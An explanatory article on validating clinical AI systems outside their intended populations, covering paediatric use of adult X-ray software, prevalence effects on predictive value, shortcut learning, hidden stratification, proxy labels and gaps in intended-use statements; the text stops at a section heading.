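# Validating clinical AI against harm outside its intended population

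## What a validation result says, and about whom

Clinical AI systems estimate something about a patient, such as the chance that chest pain is a heart attack or whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, and clinicians act on the estimate. Before clinicians rely on such a system, researchers validate it by running it on patients whose true condition they know and counting how often it is right. The result describes those patients, but hospitals then use the system on other people, such as children, patients in another city, or patients with a disease that was rare in the test. When a clinician uses a system for a group or purpose other than the one regulators authorised, this is called off-label use, as it is with medicines.

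The Korean company Lunit, for example, developed its chest X-ray software on adults' X-rays, intended version 3 for patients aged 19 or older, and reported an accuracy of 97–99% in adults. In *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, Shin, Son and colleagues (2022) ran that version on 2,273 chest X-rays of patients aged 18 or younger at one South Korean hospital and compared its output with a paediatric radiologist's reading. Its accuracy was 87.5%, and it missed about a third of the X-rays that showed disease. In a healthy four-month-old girl, it marked the thymus, a gland that is naturally large in infants, as diseased lung, with an abnormality score of 88%. The study was retrospective, so no child's treatment depended on these errors. The true figures may be somewhat worse, because the radiologist saw the software's findings before settling on the correct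 answer.

### The parts of an intended use

The age limit on Lunit's software is part of its intended use, the maker's statement of what a system is for, who uses it, on whom and where. The NHS guidance *Writing the intended purpose statement for software medical devices* lists four elements: the structure and function of the device, the population, the user and the environment. The MHRA, Britain's medical device regulator, warned in *Crafting an intended purpose* (2023) that ambiguity at this stage makes it harder to gather clinical evidence. For validation, it helps to split the statement slightly differently, into the question the system answers, the patients, the setting, the user, and the action that follows from the answer.

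T-MACS (Troponin-only Manchester Acute Coronary Syndromes), a formula in use across Greater Manchester, has all five. It estimates the probability of a heart attack in people with chest pain, in a hospital emergency department, for the clinician who examines them there. If the probability is below 2%, the patient is eligible for immediate discharge. Reynard, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, print the formula:

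log(p / (1 − p)) = −4.766 + 0.089 × troponin + 1.713 × (ECG shows ischaemia) + 2.058 × (sweating) + 1.417 × (vomiting) + 1.208 × (low blood pressure) + 0.847 × (worsening angina) + 0.607 × (pain spreading to the right arm)

Here p is the probability, and troponin is the blood level, in nanograms per litre, of a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Each bracket equals 1 if the sign is present and 0 if absent. Ischaemia means the heart muscle is short of blood. A patient with none of the signs and a troponin of 5 has a probability of about 1.3% and can go home. If the same patient is sweating, the probability rises to about 9%.

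Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, take the example of software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Good agreement with specialists' readings supports the claim that the software detects the disease in such photographs. It doesn't settle whether a particular clinic can use the software to guide referral or treatment, which needs separate evidence.

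### Reading the numbers

In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025) measured the sensitivity and specificity of a later version of the Lunit software on X-rays of 958 children aged 2 to 14 in Freiburg, Germany, of whom 200 had a relevant finding. The software scores each X-ray from 0 to 100 and calls it positive above an operating threshold, which Lunit had set at 15 for adults. Agarwal and colleagues also looked for the threshold that worked best for the children in the study, and found it was 44.5. The table applies the measured sensitivity and specificity to a hypothetical 1,000 children, 200 with a finding and 800 without.

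| | Threshold 15 (adult setting) | Threshold 44.5 (best in these children) |
|---|---|---|
| With a finding, flagged | 175 | 160 |
| With a finding, missed | 25 | 40 |
| Without a finding, flagged | 142 | 61 |
| Without a finding, not flagged | 658 | 739 |
| Sensitivity | 87.5% | 80.0% |
| Specificity | 82.3% | 92.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 55% | 72% |

Sensitivity is the share of children with a finding that the software flags, 175 of 200 at the adult setting. Specificity is the share of children without a finding that it does not flag. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged children who have a finding, and it changes with how common findings are, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If only 50 of the 1,000 children had a finding, the adult setting would produce about 212 alarms, of which 44 would be correct, a PPV of 21%. Raising the threshold to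 44.5 avoids 81 false alarms but misses 15 more children who have a finding. The results at 44.5 probably overstate its performance, because Agarwal and colleagues chose that threshold using the same children they tested it on.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on the decision threshold. It is the chance that a random patient with the condition scores above a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect, and the Freiburg figure was 0.94. Because the AUROC depends only on how patients are ranked, halving every predicted risk would not change it. With T-MACS that would be dangerous, because a patient at 3% would drop to 1.5%, below the discharge threshold. It would also ruin calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates. In practice, models sometimes rank patients well but are poorly calibrated. A heart-attack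 model in *Machine learning for diagnosing non-ST-segment elevation myocardial infarction* (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.91 with one blood test and 0.96 with repeated tests in patients from outside its development data, but predicted more heart attacks than occurred.

### An average over the patients who were there

All of these measures are averages over the patients in the test, so they can hide poor performance in one group, as the Korean study shows. Excluding enlarged hearts (doctors judge heart size differently in infants), the software was right on 89.5% of X-rays. Children aged two or younger accounted for 759 of the 2,273 X-rays but 81.5% of the 238 errors, so accuracy was about 74% for them and 97% for everyone else. If these young children had made up 1% of the test instead of a third, the software would have scored almost 97% overall, even with the same error rate in that group.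 A test that included none of them would not have revealed the problem.

A good validation result is no evidence of how a system performs in a group that was absent from the validation data. Performance in that group may be worse or much the same. In *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026) found 20 studies in which researchers had applied adult imaging systems unchanged to children. All but two reported a loss of performance. A thyroid ultrasound model performed about as well in children, with an AUROC of 0.91–0.93 against 0.92–0.94 in earlier adult studies. Several of the 20 studies include the same children, so they provide less evidence than 20 independent studies would.

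A program that scores better in the tested population won't necessarily score better elsewhere, either. In one of the comparisons that Laborie and colleagues reviewed, two programs looked for small nodules in lung scans. In adults, the first program found 95.5% of the nodules and the second found 83.9%. In children, the first found only 53.1% and the second found 68.4%. Newer technology has not removed the problem. In *From Adults to Children*, Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) trained eight models on adults' chest X-rays. Six were foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of data. AUROC reached about 0.92 on adults and about 0.78 on children. Every model lost more than 0.10, and the models that did well on adults did not reliably lose less. Some of the gap may come from the labels, because three radiologists had marked each adult training image and only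 one had marked each child's.

A case is in-distribution if it resembles those a system was built and tested on, and out-of-distribution if it does not. One hospital usually has both. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, sorted patients in a Dutch heart-valve registry by how closely they resembled the patients used to build a mortality model. In some settings, the model's overall performance was acceptable even though it performed poorly in particular subgroups. In others, its overall performance looked poor, but it did as well on some groups as in its original test once the comparison allowed for differences between patients.

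### Internal, external and targeted validation

Internal validation uses patients from the same source as the development data. Its crudest form scores a model on the same patients used to build it, which tends to overestimate performance because the model has fitted accidents of that sample as well as real patterns. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) shows how large the error can be, using models of death after injury built on random subsets of a trial with 20,207 patients. On small subsets, the AUROC in the model's own data ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, while the large-sample value was 0.815. Bootstrapping corrects for the average overestimate. The researcher rebuilds the model many times on random resamples of the patients, measures how much worse each rebuilt model performs on the original patients than on its own resample, and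 subtracts the average drop from the original model's score.

External validation tests a model on patients from a different source than its development data, and many researchers treat it as the gold standard. Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) argue in *Targeted validation* that a different source is of little value unless it is relevant to the model's intended use. Researchers often choose a dataset because it is readily available, so the result may describe patients the model isn't intended for. A hospital needs targeted validation, which tests the model in the population and setting where the hospital will use it.

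Sperrin and colleagues use T-MACS as an example. Its developers built it on data from one Manchester hospital and tested it in other hospitals there. A London hospital that wanted to use the same formula would have different patients, so the Manchester results would be of limited value and it would need a targeted validation of its own. A study that tested T-MACS in Australia and New Zealand offers little evidence for a British hospital but would be very valuable to an Australian one. Sperrin and colleagues call a difference between the tested and target populations a validation gap, and a hospital must either close that gap or argue that it does not matter.

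Gilman, Alghamdi and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Novel Point of Care High‐Sensitivity Troponin Assay*, tested T-MACS, a formula used in emergency departments, on ambulance patients, using signs that British paramedics had recorded at the scene. Sensitivity was 98.9%, so the formula still missed very few heart attacks. But it ruled out a heart attack in only 19.7% of patients, compared with more than 40% in the British studies that Reynard and colleagues cite. A small change in one input probably contributed. Paramedics recorded whether the ECG was abnormal in any way, while the formula's ECG item is meant for ischaemia, and a "yes" to that item alone puts the probability at 4.5%, too high for discharge whatever the blood test result. The study did not test how the blood test performs in a paramedic's hands, because a scientist ran the samples later in a laboratory.

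Sperrin and colleagues conclude, against common practice, that external validation is sometimes unnecessary. If developers built a model on data from Hospital A, and clinicians will use the model there, its performance on other hospitals' patients is irrelevant. A thorough internal validation is the better test, provided that the dataset is large, the correction for overly favourable performance estimates repeats every step of model building, and the developers check performance across time periods and demographic groups. Collins and colleagues likewise criticise editors who demand external validation in every paper that introduces a model, but the two papers share several authors, so their opinions are hardly independent.

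The argument is persuasive for a formula with seven visible inputs but weaker for software that reads images. Mukundan and colleagues point out that a random split of one dataset can leave the same artefact in both halves. If a network has learned to use a shortcut, such as a scanner marking that predicts the answer without being a sign of the disease, the shortcut will improve its score in internal validation. The hospital may not discover the problem until it buys a new scanner.

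### Why no model is validated in general

If every validation result is specific to a population and a setting, the phrase "a validated model" is incomplete. Sperrin and colleagues would accept only "validated for" a named group. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) go further in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, giving three reasons why no amount of testing completes validation.

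Patient populations vary, even between hospitals with the same admission criteria. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere, and every model ranked patients by risk more accurately at the cancer centres. Performance depends on how much patients differ from one another as well as on their average, because similar patients are harder to rank. Across 104 cardiovascular models, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 in development to 0.64 in outside data, and about a third of the fall occurred because the outside patients were more alike.

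Measurements also vary, because hospitals use different scanners and laboratory kits and clinicians record the same fact differently. Among clinicians assessing ovarian tumours, the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20%, partly because some asked more carefully and partly because they disagreed on what counted. A model can even perform worse on better measurements if its developers built it on less accurate data.

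Populations and measurements also change over time. Models trained to predict kidney injury from American veterans' hospital admissions in 2003 kept an AUROC of about 0.75 through 2012 but increasingly overestimated the risk.

Testing a model in many places reduces the uncertainty about how it will perform elsewhere but doesn't remove it. Researchers tested one model that predicts death from COVID-19 on 24 patient groups in 16 countries. In the pooled results, 65 patients died for every 100 deaths the model predicted, but the statistical range for a new hospital was 23 to 189. Van Calster and colleagues concede that consistently good results from tens of locations would be reassuring, and Sperrin and colleagues accept that low variation between tested hospitals gives some confidence about untested ones. The title of Van Calster's paper is a claim about proof, but a hospital can act sensibly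 on less than proof if it knows which patients the results came from.

### Three routes to harm

A system that passed a fair test can come to harm patients through a new population, a new question, or the passage of time.

Performance can fall even when the new population differs less from the original than infants do from adults. *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity* (2025) reports that models for children with suspected appendicitis performed worse when researchers moved them from one hospital to another, in part because appendicitis was not equally common at the two hospitals. Wrong outputs can harm patients through the care decisions that follow. An infant whose normal thymus the software flags as abnormal may get a needless scan or antibiotics, and a child whose pneumonia it misses may wait for treatment.

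A model can be used for a new question even when the patients are from its intended population. Lunit's software detects ten findings. In Freiburg, a ten-year-old had a history of bone cancer in a rib, and the software highlighted the right spot but labelled it consolidation, fibrosis and nodule, the nearest terms it had. A clinician who trusted the label would have looked for lung disease. The change can be subtler. Collins and colleagues give the example of using a model that predicts what will happen within one year to predict what will happen within two, where nothing on the screen would look wrong.

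A model can become less accurate over time even if nobody changes how it is used. EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, and Van Calster and colleagues report its performance over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start it predicted 5.6% mortality and 4.1% of patients died. By the end it predicted 7.6% and 2.8% died, while its AUROC showed no steady decline. A surgeon who relied on the later figure might have refused an operation that the patient would very probably have survived. Using a model can also make it less accurate, because if its warnings lead to treatment that works, the predicted events do not happen. Reynard and colleagues expected this of T-MACS, and in 2021 they set out a plan to check it against about 14,000 visits by patients whose care it had already guided.

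## Why an accurate system fails in a different population

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a system was tested on and the data it is used on. Many shifts are harmless. Harmful ones usually have one of five causes: the disease is rarer, the system relies on a shortcut, one label covers several kinds of disease, the system predicts something other than what the clinician wants to know, or clinics take their measurements differently. Developers who doubt a result often collect data on more patients from the same source, but that would not reveal most of these problems.

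### A rarer disease

Suppose a system has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. The table compares 1,000 patients in a specialist clinic, where 20% have the disease, with 1,000 people in a screening programme, where 1% do.

| | Clinic (20% have the disease) | Screening (1% have the disease) |
|---|---|---|
| With the disease, flagged | 180 | 9 |
| With the disease, missed | 20 | 1 |
| Without the disease, flagged | 80 | 99 |
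| Without the disease, not flagged | 720 | 891 |
| Positive predictive value | 180 / 260 = 69% | 9 / 108 = 8% |

The screening programme has 99 healthy people for every patient with the disease, so a false alarm in one healthy person out of ten adds up to eleven false alarms for every correct one. The general formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

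Prevalence is the share of people who have the disease. Lower prevalence makes negative results more trustworthy. Only one of the 892 unflagged people in the screening programme has the disease, compared with 20 of 740 in the clinic. The harm comes from acting on positive results as if they were as likely to be correct as in the clinic.

*Automated detection of hyperdense artery sign on non-contrast CT* (Tsuji, Ishii and colleagues, 2026) tested stroke software in two groups of Japanese patients. The software checks plain CT scans for a clot in a large brain artery, so that the hospital can prepare for treatment while waiting for a more detailed scan. In a group from five stroke centres, 66% of patients had a blocked artery and 92% of the alerts were correct. Among consecutive patients with a suspected stroke at a single hospital, 15.5% had a blockage and only 44% of the alerts were correct.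 Sensitivity was similar in the two groups (76% and 74%), and specificity was 87% in the first and 83% in the second. At the second group's prevalence, the first group's sensitivity and specificity would make 52% of alerts correct, so the difference in prevalence accounts for most of the fall.

Even a system with very high specificity can produce mostly false alerts when a disease is rare. *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?* (2026) describes a test of software that searches for unsuspected lung clots, using routine scans from more than 3,000 cancer patients. Sensitivity was 97.3% and specificity 97.7%, but only 1.3% of patients had a clot, so 68 of the 104 alerts were false.

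The formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one population to the next, which is only roughly true. In a large sample of diagnostic studies, Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that higher prevalence was associated with higher sensitivity and lower specificity. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) describe the same pattern in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. A likely reason is that places with many cases also have more advanced cases, which are easier to detect, and more patients with other illnesses that resemble the disease. The stroke software did not fit this pattern. Its specificity was slightly lower where blockages were rarer, though the difference could have been due to chance.

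Testing more patients from the specialist clinic would have given more precise estimates of the sensitivity, the specificity and the clinic's own PPV, but it would not have revealed the problem, because none of these is the PPV in a screening programme. However, this is the easiest of the five causes to foresee. A hospital that knows roughly how common the disease is among its patients can use the formula to make a first estimate of the PPV before it runs the software on anyone.

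### Shortcuts

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) was an early demonstration of how shortcuts fail at another hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a model on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana.

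The AUROC of 0.931 was misleading even for the two original hospitals. When Zech and colleagues scored the same network on each hospital separately, its AUROC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, about the same as for networks trained on one hospital alone. It reached 0.931 only when they pooled the patients. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH, so a network that could identify the hospital could rank most patients correctly without using any evidence from their lungs. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, gave an AUROC of 0.861.

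A second network, trained only to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was right for more than 99.9% of images from both hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. When the researchers divided images into 49 squares, an average of about 36 squares were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the token would not have solved the problem.

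Zech and colleagues then tested the explanation by assembling five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUROC at those two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
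| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The balanced set produced the lowest score at the hospitals that supplied the training data and the highest in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but this pattern would be expected if the network was using the hospital to help predict pneumonia.

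Shortcuts also exist within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). A hospital that builds and tests a model on its own patients can therefore still end up with one that partly recognises departments.

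Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, measured how much of a model's accuracy came from such clues. Their network detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. Networks using the same images could also predict which scanner took the picture (AUROC 1.00) and whether the doctor had ordered it as a priority (0.79). These facts help predict fractures because, for example, doctors hurry when they suspect one. A model that used only such facts about hospital process predicted fractures better than the image network, with an AUROC of 0.89.

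The researchers then built test sets that matched patients with and without fractures on background variables, so that those variables no longer predicted a fracture. Matching on age and sex barely changed the AUROC (0.76). Adding body mass index, pain and recent falls lowered it to 0.67, and adding the hospital variables lowered it to 0.52, close to guessing. The network would therefore have been unreliable for a patient with a fracture who had an unremarkable history and a routine X-ray on an ordinary scanner.

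A doctor already knows that the patient is 85 and fell yesterday. If the network's score mostly reflects those facts, a doctor who treats it as independent evidence counts them twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this and found only a small loss. Combining the score with patient data as if the two were independent gave 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together.

Not every accurate model depends on shortcuts. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching with Gale and colleagues' hip-fracture model from Adelaide, and its AUROC stayed at 0.99. They had fewer variables to match on, so the test was less strict, but a drop like the one in their own model would have been hard to miss.

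Newer models still encode which medical centre an image came from. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a study by De Jong and colleagues of ten foundation models for pathology, which analyse microscope images of tissue. For nine of the ten, a simple classifier could predict the centre from the model's internal output with 93–99% accuracy. That alone would not prove harm, because a model can carry information that it never uses for a diagnosis. But De Jong and colleagues also traced the classification errors to misleading similarities between images from the same centre.

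Analyzing the existing patients hospital by hospital and testing the system at a third site exposed the shortcut. A larger sample from Mount Sinai and the NIH would only have confirmed the 0.931 result. However, splitting the data by hospital will not reveal a shortcut that works the same way throughout the original population.

### Several kinds of disease under one label

A label such as "lung cancer" or "fracture" covers cases that look different and carry different risks. A system's average performance can hide failure on a rare and dangerous subtype, just as it can hide failure in one age group. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call this hidden stratification (*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, 2019).

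Their main example is pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and the lung collapses. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is visible on an X-ray. A widely copied type of network, trained on the NIH's public X-rays, detected pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The team then labelled every case in the test set and found that 80% had one. The AUROC was 0.94 and the PPV 0.90 for cases with a drain, compared with 0.77 and 0.60 for those without.

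The overall figure therefore mostly describes patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. An emergency department would need the software for people who have just arrived with a collapsed lung and no drain, for whom a missed diagnosis can be fatal. Moving the software there would change the mix of cases from mostly treated to almost entirely untreated, even if pneumothorax were equally common in both places.

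In this example the drain is also a shortcut, but a system can fail on a hidden subtype without using a shortcut, because the subtype is rare or hard to see. A hip-fracture detector in the same study found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

Hidden subtypes can also look like bias against a group of patients. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined a gap between men and women in the accuracy of pneumothorax detection. Drains were more common in one sex than the other, and once the researchers balanced the data for drains, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Someone who saw only the original gap might have collected more X-rays of the sex with lower accuracy, which would not have removed the model's reliance on drains.

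Chest drains still affect more recent models, to varying degrees. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six vision-language models, which learn from images together with written reports. Five detected pneumothorax better when a drain was present, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The sixth did not, but it had detected pneumothorax no better than chance on another dataset.

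*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal output of MedCLIP, one of those five models. The gap was much smaller, with an AUROC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. Using the model differently may have reduced the gap, but labelling errors could also have hidden part of it. The drain labels for patients without pneumothorax came from another network, and when the researchers looked at five images themselves, three labelled "no drain" contained one. The classifier was also overconfident, so a clinician could not have relied on the percentages it gave.

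Average accuracy can also conceal failure on an entire diagnosis. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked five openly available models yes-or-no questions about seven findings on chest X-rays. Two of them, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, detected none of 432 pneumothoraces. Their fluent explanations described the lungs as well expanded when they were not. Both models also missed every pneumothorax in a second dataset, in which radiologists had outlined each one, including the 144 largest. A version of Qwen2.5-VL ten times the size found 19 of the original 432.

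These two models are weak evidence that averages mislead, because their overall accuracy, 53% and 52%, was already too close to the 50% expected from guessing for anyone to trust them. MedGemma is a better example. It had the highest overall accuracy of the five, 70%, and detected 95% of cases of atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue. But it also reported atelectasis in 68% of X-rays that had none, and it missed 62% of the pneumothoraces. All five models are small by the standards of late 2026, and Kale and Bajwa did not test the strongest commercial ones.

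Unlike the previous two causes, this one can be visible in the original data. One in five pneumothorax cases in the NIH test set had no drain, but a radiologist had to label those cases and score them separately. More patients from the same source would help when a subtype is present but too rare to measure, but not if nobody labels the subtype or if it never occurs at the original hospital.

### An accurate answer to the wrong question

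A system can predict its target correctly and still mislead clinicians if the target differs from what they want to know. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One of the project's models learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the data because doctors knew that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma and often sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

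The model estimated the risk of death for patients who receive the usual care, but the hospital needed to know the risk for patients who would be sent home. These risks are very different for someone with asthma, and a hospital that followed the model would have withdrawn the treatment that made the prediction true. The researchers noticed the problem because the model consisted of readable rules. They could easily have missed the same association in a network with millions of parameters.

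*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examined a system that American health organisations used to choose patients for extra support. The system was meant to find those with the greatest health needs, but it predicted future healthcare costs, which are easier to obtain from records. Black patients generated lower costs than equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. A test of how well the system predicted costs would not have revealed this problem. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

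Medical records contain many such stand-ins, because they record what clinicians did as well as what was wrong with the patient. Badgeley and colleagues cite a study by Agniel and colleagues of laboratory tests that were associated with death. For 68% of those tests, the timing of the order predicted death better than the result did. An urgent test in the middle of the night is strong evidence that the doctor was worried, but a model that relies on this evidence is of little use to a doctor who is not yet worried.

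The pneumonia labels that Zech and colleagues used have a similar weakness. They came from radiologists' written reports, and at Mount Sinai an X-ray counted as positive if the radiologist explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Diagnosing pneumonia also requires symptoms and other clinical signs. The network was therefore learning to predict what a radiologist would write, and some of the large difference in prevalence between the hospitals probably reflects how the researchers turned reports into labels.

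If anything, more data from the original population makes this problem worse, because the model estimates the wrong quantity more precisely and people trust the result more. Data from other hospitals may not help either. Zech and colleagues point out that a model that exploits common medical practice may generalise well but have little clinical use. If hospitals everywhere send patients with asthma to intensive care, the asthma rule will pass external validation at any of them. Finding the error takes someone who knows how patients receive care and asks what each label in the data records.

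### Different measurements and working conditions

The clearest evidence that equipment affects a system's output comes from studies that vary only the equipment. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness* (2026) cites one in which researchers scanned the same tissue slides on different machines. The AUROC stayed largely the same, but calibration shifted from scanner to scanner. A hospital with a fixed operating threshold could therefore flag more or fewer patients after buying a new scanner, even if its patients had not changed.

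Working conditions can matter as much as equipment. Google developed a system that detects diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness, with about 90% accuracy in the laboratory. In Thailand, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to specialists, and a result could take ten weeks. The system could deliver one in ten minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed its use in eleven Thai clinics and interviewed the nurses for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020).

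According to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, the developers had trained the system on high-resolution images, while the nurses often had to photograph dozens of patients quickly in poor light. The system rejected images that were not clear enough. TechRecipe, a technology news site, reported that more than a fifth of the images could not be diagnosed and that slow internet connections delayed the uploads. Rejecting a blurred photograph is safer than guessing, but the patient then needs another photograph or a visit to a specialist, which causes the delay the system was supposed to prevent.

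Laboratory accuracy usually leaves out photographs that the system rejects. If a system rejects a fifth of all photographs and is correct on 90% of the rest, it gives a correct answer for only 72% of the total. Whether the patients in the other 28% are harmed depends on what the clinic does next, which accuracy figures don't measure.

The Thai study does not show that the system misdiagnosed the photographs it accepted. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a much larger test in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. Among 7,651 patients, the system was 94.7% accurate for disease that threatened sight, and specialists checked every image as a safeguard. Staff referred 31.5% of the patients, some because their images were unreadable. Together, the two studies suggest that the software itself worked in Thailand, and that much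 of the difficulty lay in obtaining usable images and getting prompt results.

Unreadable images also occur outside Thailand. In *Diabetic retinopathy screening*, a study of automated screening at an American clinic for low-income patients, 53 of 180 results were inconclusive. The reported specificity of 65.7% is possible only if the researchers counted inconclusive results as positive, which is fair because those patients also had to see an eye doctor. The clinic's patients still benefited in one respect, as 55.4% of those referred went to a follow-up examination within a year, compared with 18.7% before.

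Testing on more images from the original source would not have revealed these problems, because those images would have come from the same cameras and unhurried photographers. A developer could learn something from the original data by counting the images the research team discarded as unusable. The rest depends on lighting, staffing and internet connections, which a developer can observe only in the clinics.

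### How common the loss is

Several reviews have compared how radiology systems perform on patients from their original source and on patients from elsewhere. The best known, by Yu and colleagues, covered 86 algorithms. Of these, 81% did worse on external data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUROC, according to *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025). A 2022 review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, found 77 studies allowing a direct comparison. Performance fell by 6% on average, with results ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% loss. Seventeen of the 77 lost more than 10%, a share close to the one Yu and colleagues found. The reviews may include some of the same studies, so they may not be fully independent.

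Some loss of performance is therefore normal, but it is usually modest. Suleman and colleagues looked for newer evidence, from 2022 to 2025, and found only six studies that met their criteria. The median fall in AUROC was about 0.03. Their figures give little support to their conclusion that specificity suffers most. Specificity rose in two of the four studies that report it and changed by one percentage point in a third. The conclusion rests on the fourth, in which the specificity of software for detecting neck fractures fell from 94% to 70% in a group of older trauma patients, while its sensitivity stayed the same. Those patients would have faced five times as many false alarms, an increase that the median fall in AUROC does not show.

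Reviews of single diseases also show that average performance is a poor guide to how a system will perform at one hospital. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (2026) found a pooled sensitivity of 0.92 in studies with internal validation only and 0.90 in those with external validation. But the range predicted for a new external setting ran from 0.32 to 0.99, so a hospital adopting one of these systems could have found nearly every patient with lupus or missed about two thirds of them.

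How well a model works in a new population seems to depend on the kind of data it uses. In *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (2026), several models that used brain scans kept their accuracy on outside patients. Models that used speech tended to lose more, and one fell from an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.78 on recordings from other groups. A handwriting and movement model with a balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of about 82% scored between 38% and 65% on languages missing from its training data. This pattern is unsurprising, since speech and writing differ more between countries than brain anatomy does, but the review compares only a few studies of each kind.

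All of these figures come from the minority of systems that someone chose to test elsewhere. Only 9 of the 29 lupus studies included independent external validation, and the share in the 2022 radiology review was 31%. The untested systems could be better or worse. The Epic Sepsis Model was already in wide use in American hospitals when outside researchers found that it performed far below its developer's figures.

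## Finding the patients and uses that were never tested

Before buying a system, a hospital can find many gaps in its testing by comparing three groups of patients: those the maker intends the system for, those the maker tested it on, and those the hospital treats. Public documents describe the first two groups, though often badly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes approval documents for nearly all the AI devices it authorises. In the European Union, the maker sets the intended purpose through the label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation.

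### Reading the intended use

*How AI should be used in radiology* (Van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues, 2024) checked the intended-use statements of 139 radiology products on the European market for six items taken from international standards: the medical condition, the body part, the patients, the user, the setting, and how the software works. Most statements included the body part (115) and how the software works (116), but only 29 included the patient population and 24 the setting. Seven statements had all six items, and 78 had three or fewer. The makers of 46 other products never replied, so statements across the whole market may be less complete.

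One product's entire statement was "artificial intelligence software for prioritization of radiographs and emphasis of abnormalities". A hospital could not tell from this whether the software was for broken wrists or pneumonia, or for children. Even a statement with all six items can leave gaps. One breast ultrasound product was for patients with soft-tissue breast lesions whose doctors had referred them for a diagnostic scan. That excludes women without a known or suspected lesion, but the statement gave no age range and didn't mention men or breastfeeding women. When a statement doesn't mention a group, the hospital should treat the software's performance in that group as unknown until it has seen the test data.

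Disclaimers can make the problem worse by contradicting a product's own claims. Van Leeuwen and colleagues found disclaimers in 56 statements, and 13 of these had this contradiction. One chest X-ray product listed suspected findings and marked their locations. Its maker also wrote that it was not for diagnosis or for planning a patient's care, so a clinician who followed the disclaimer would have little use for the list.

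### What US clearance shows

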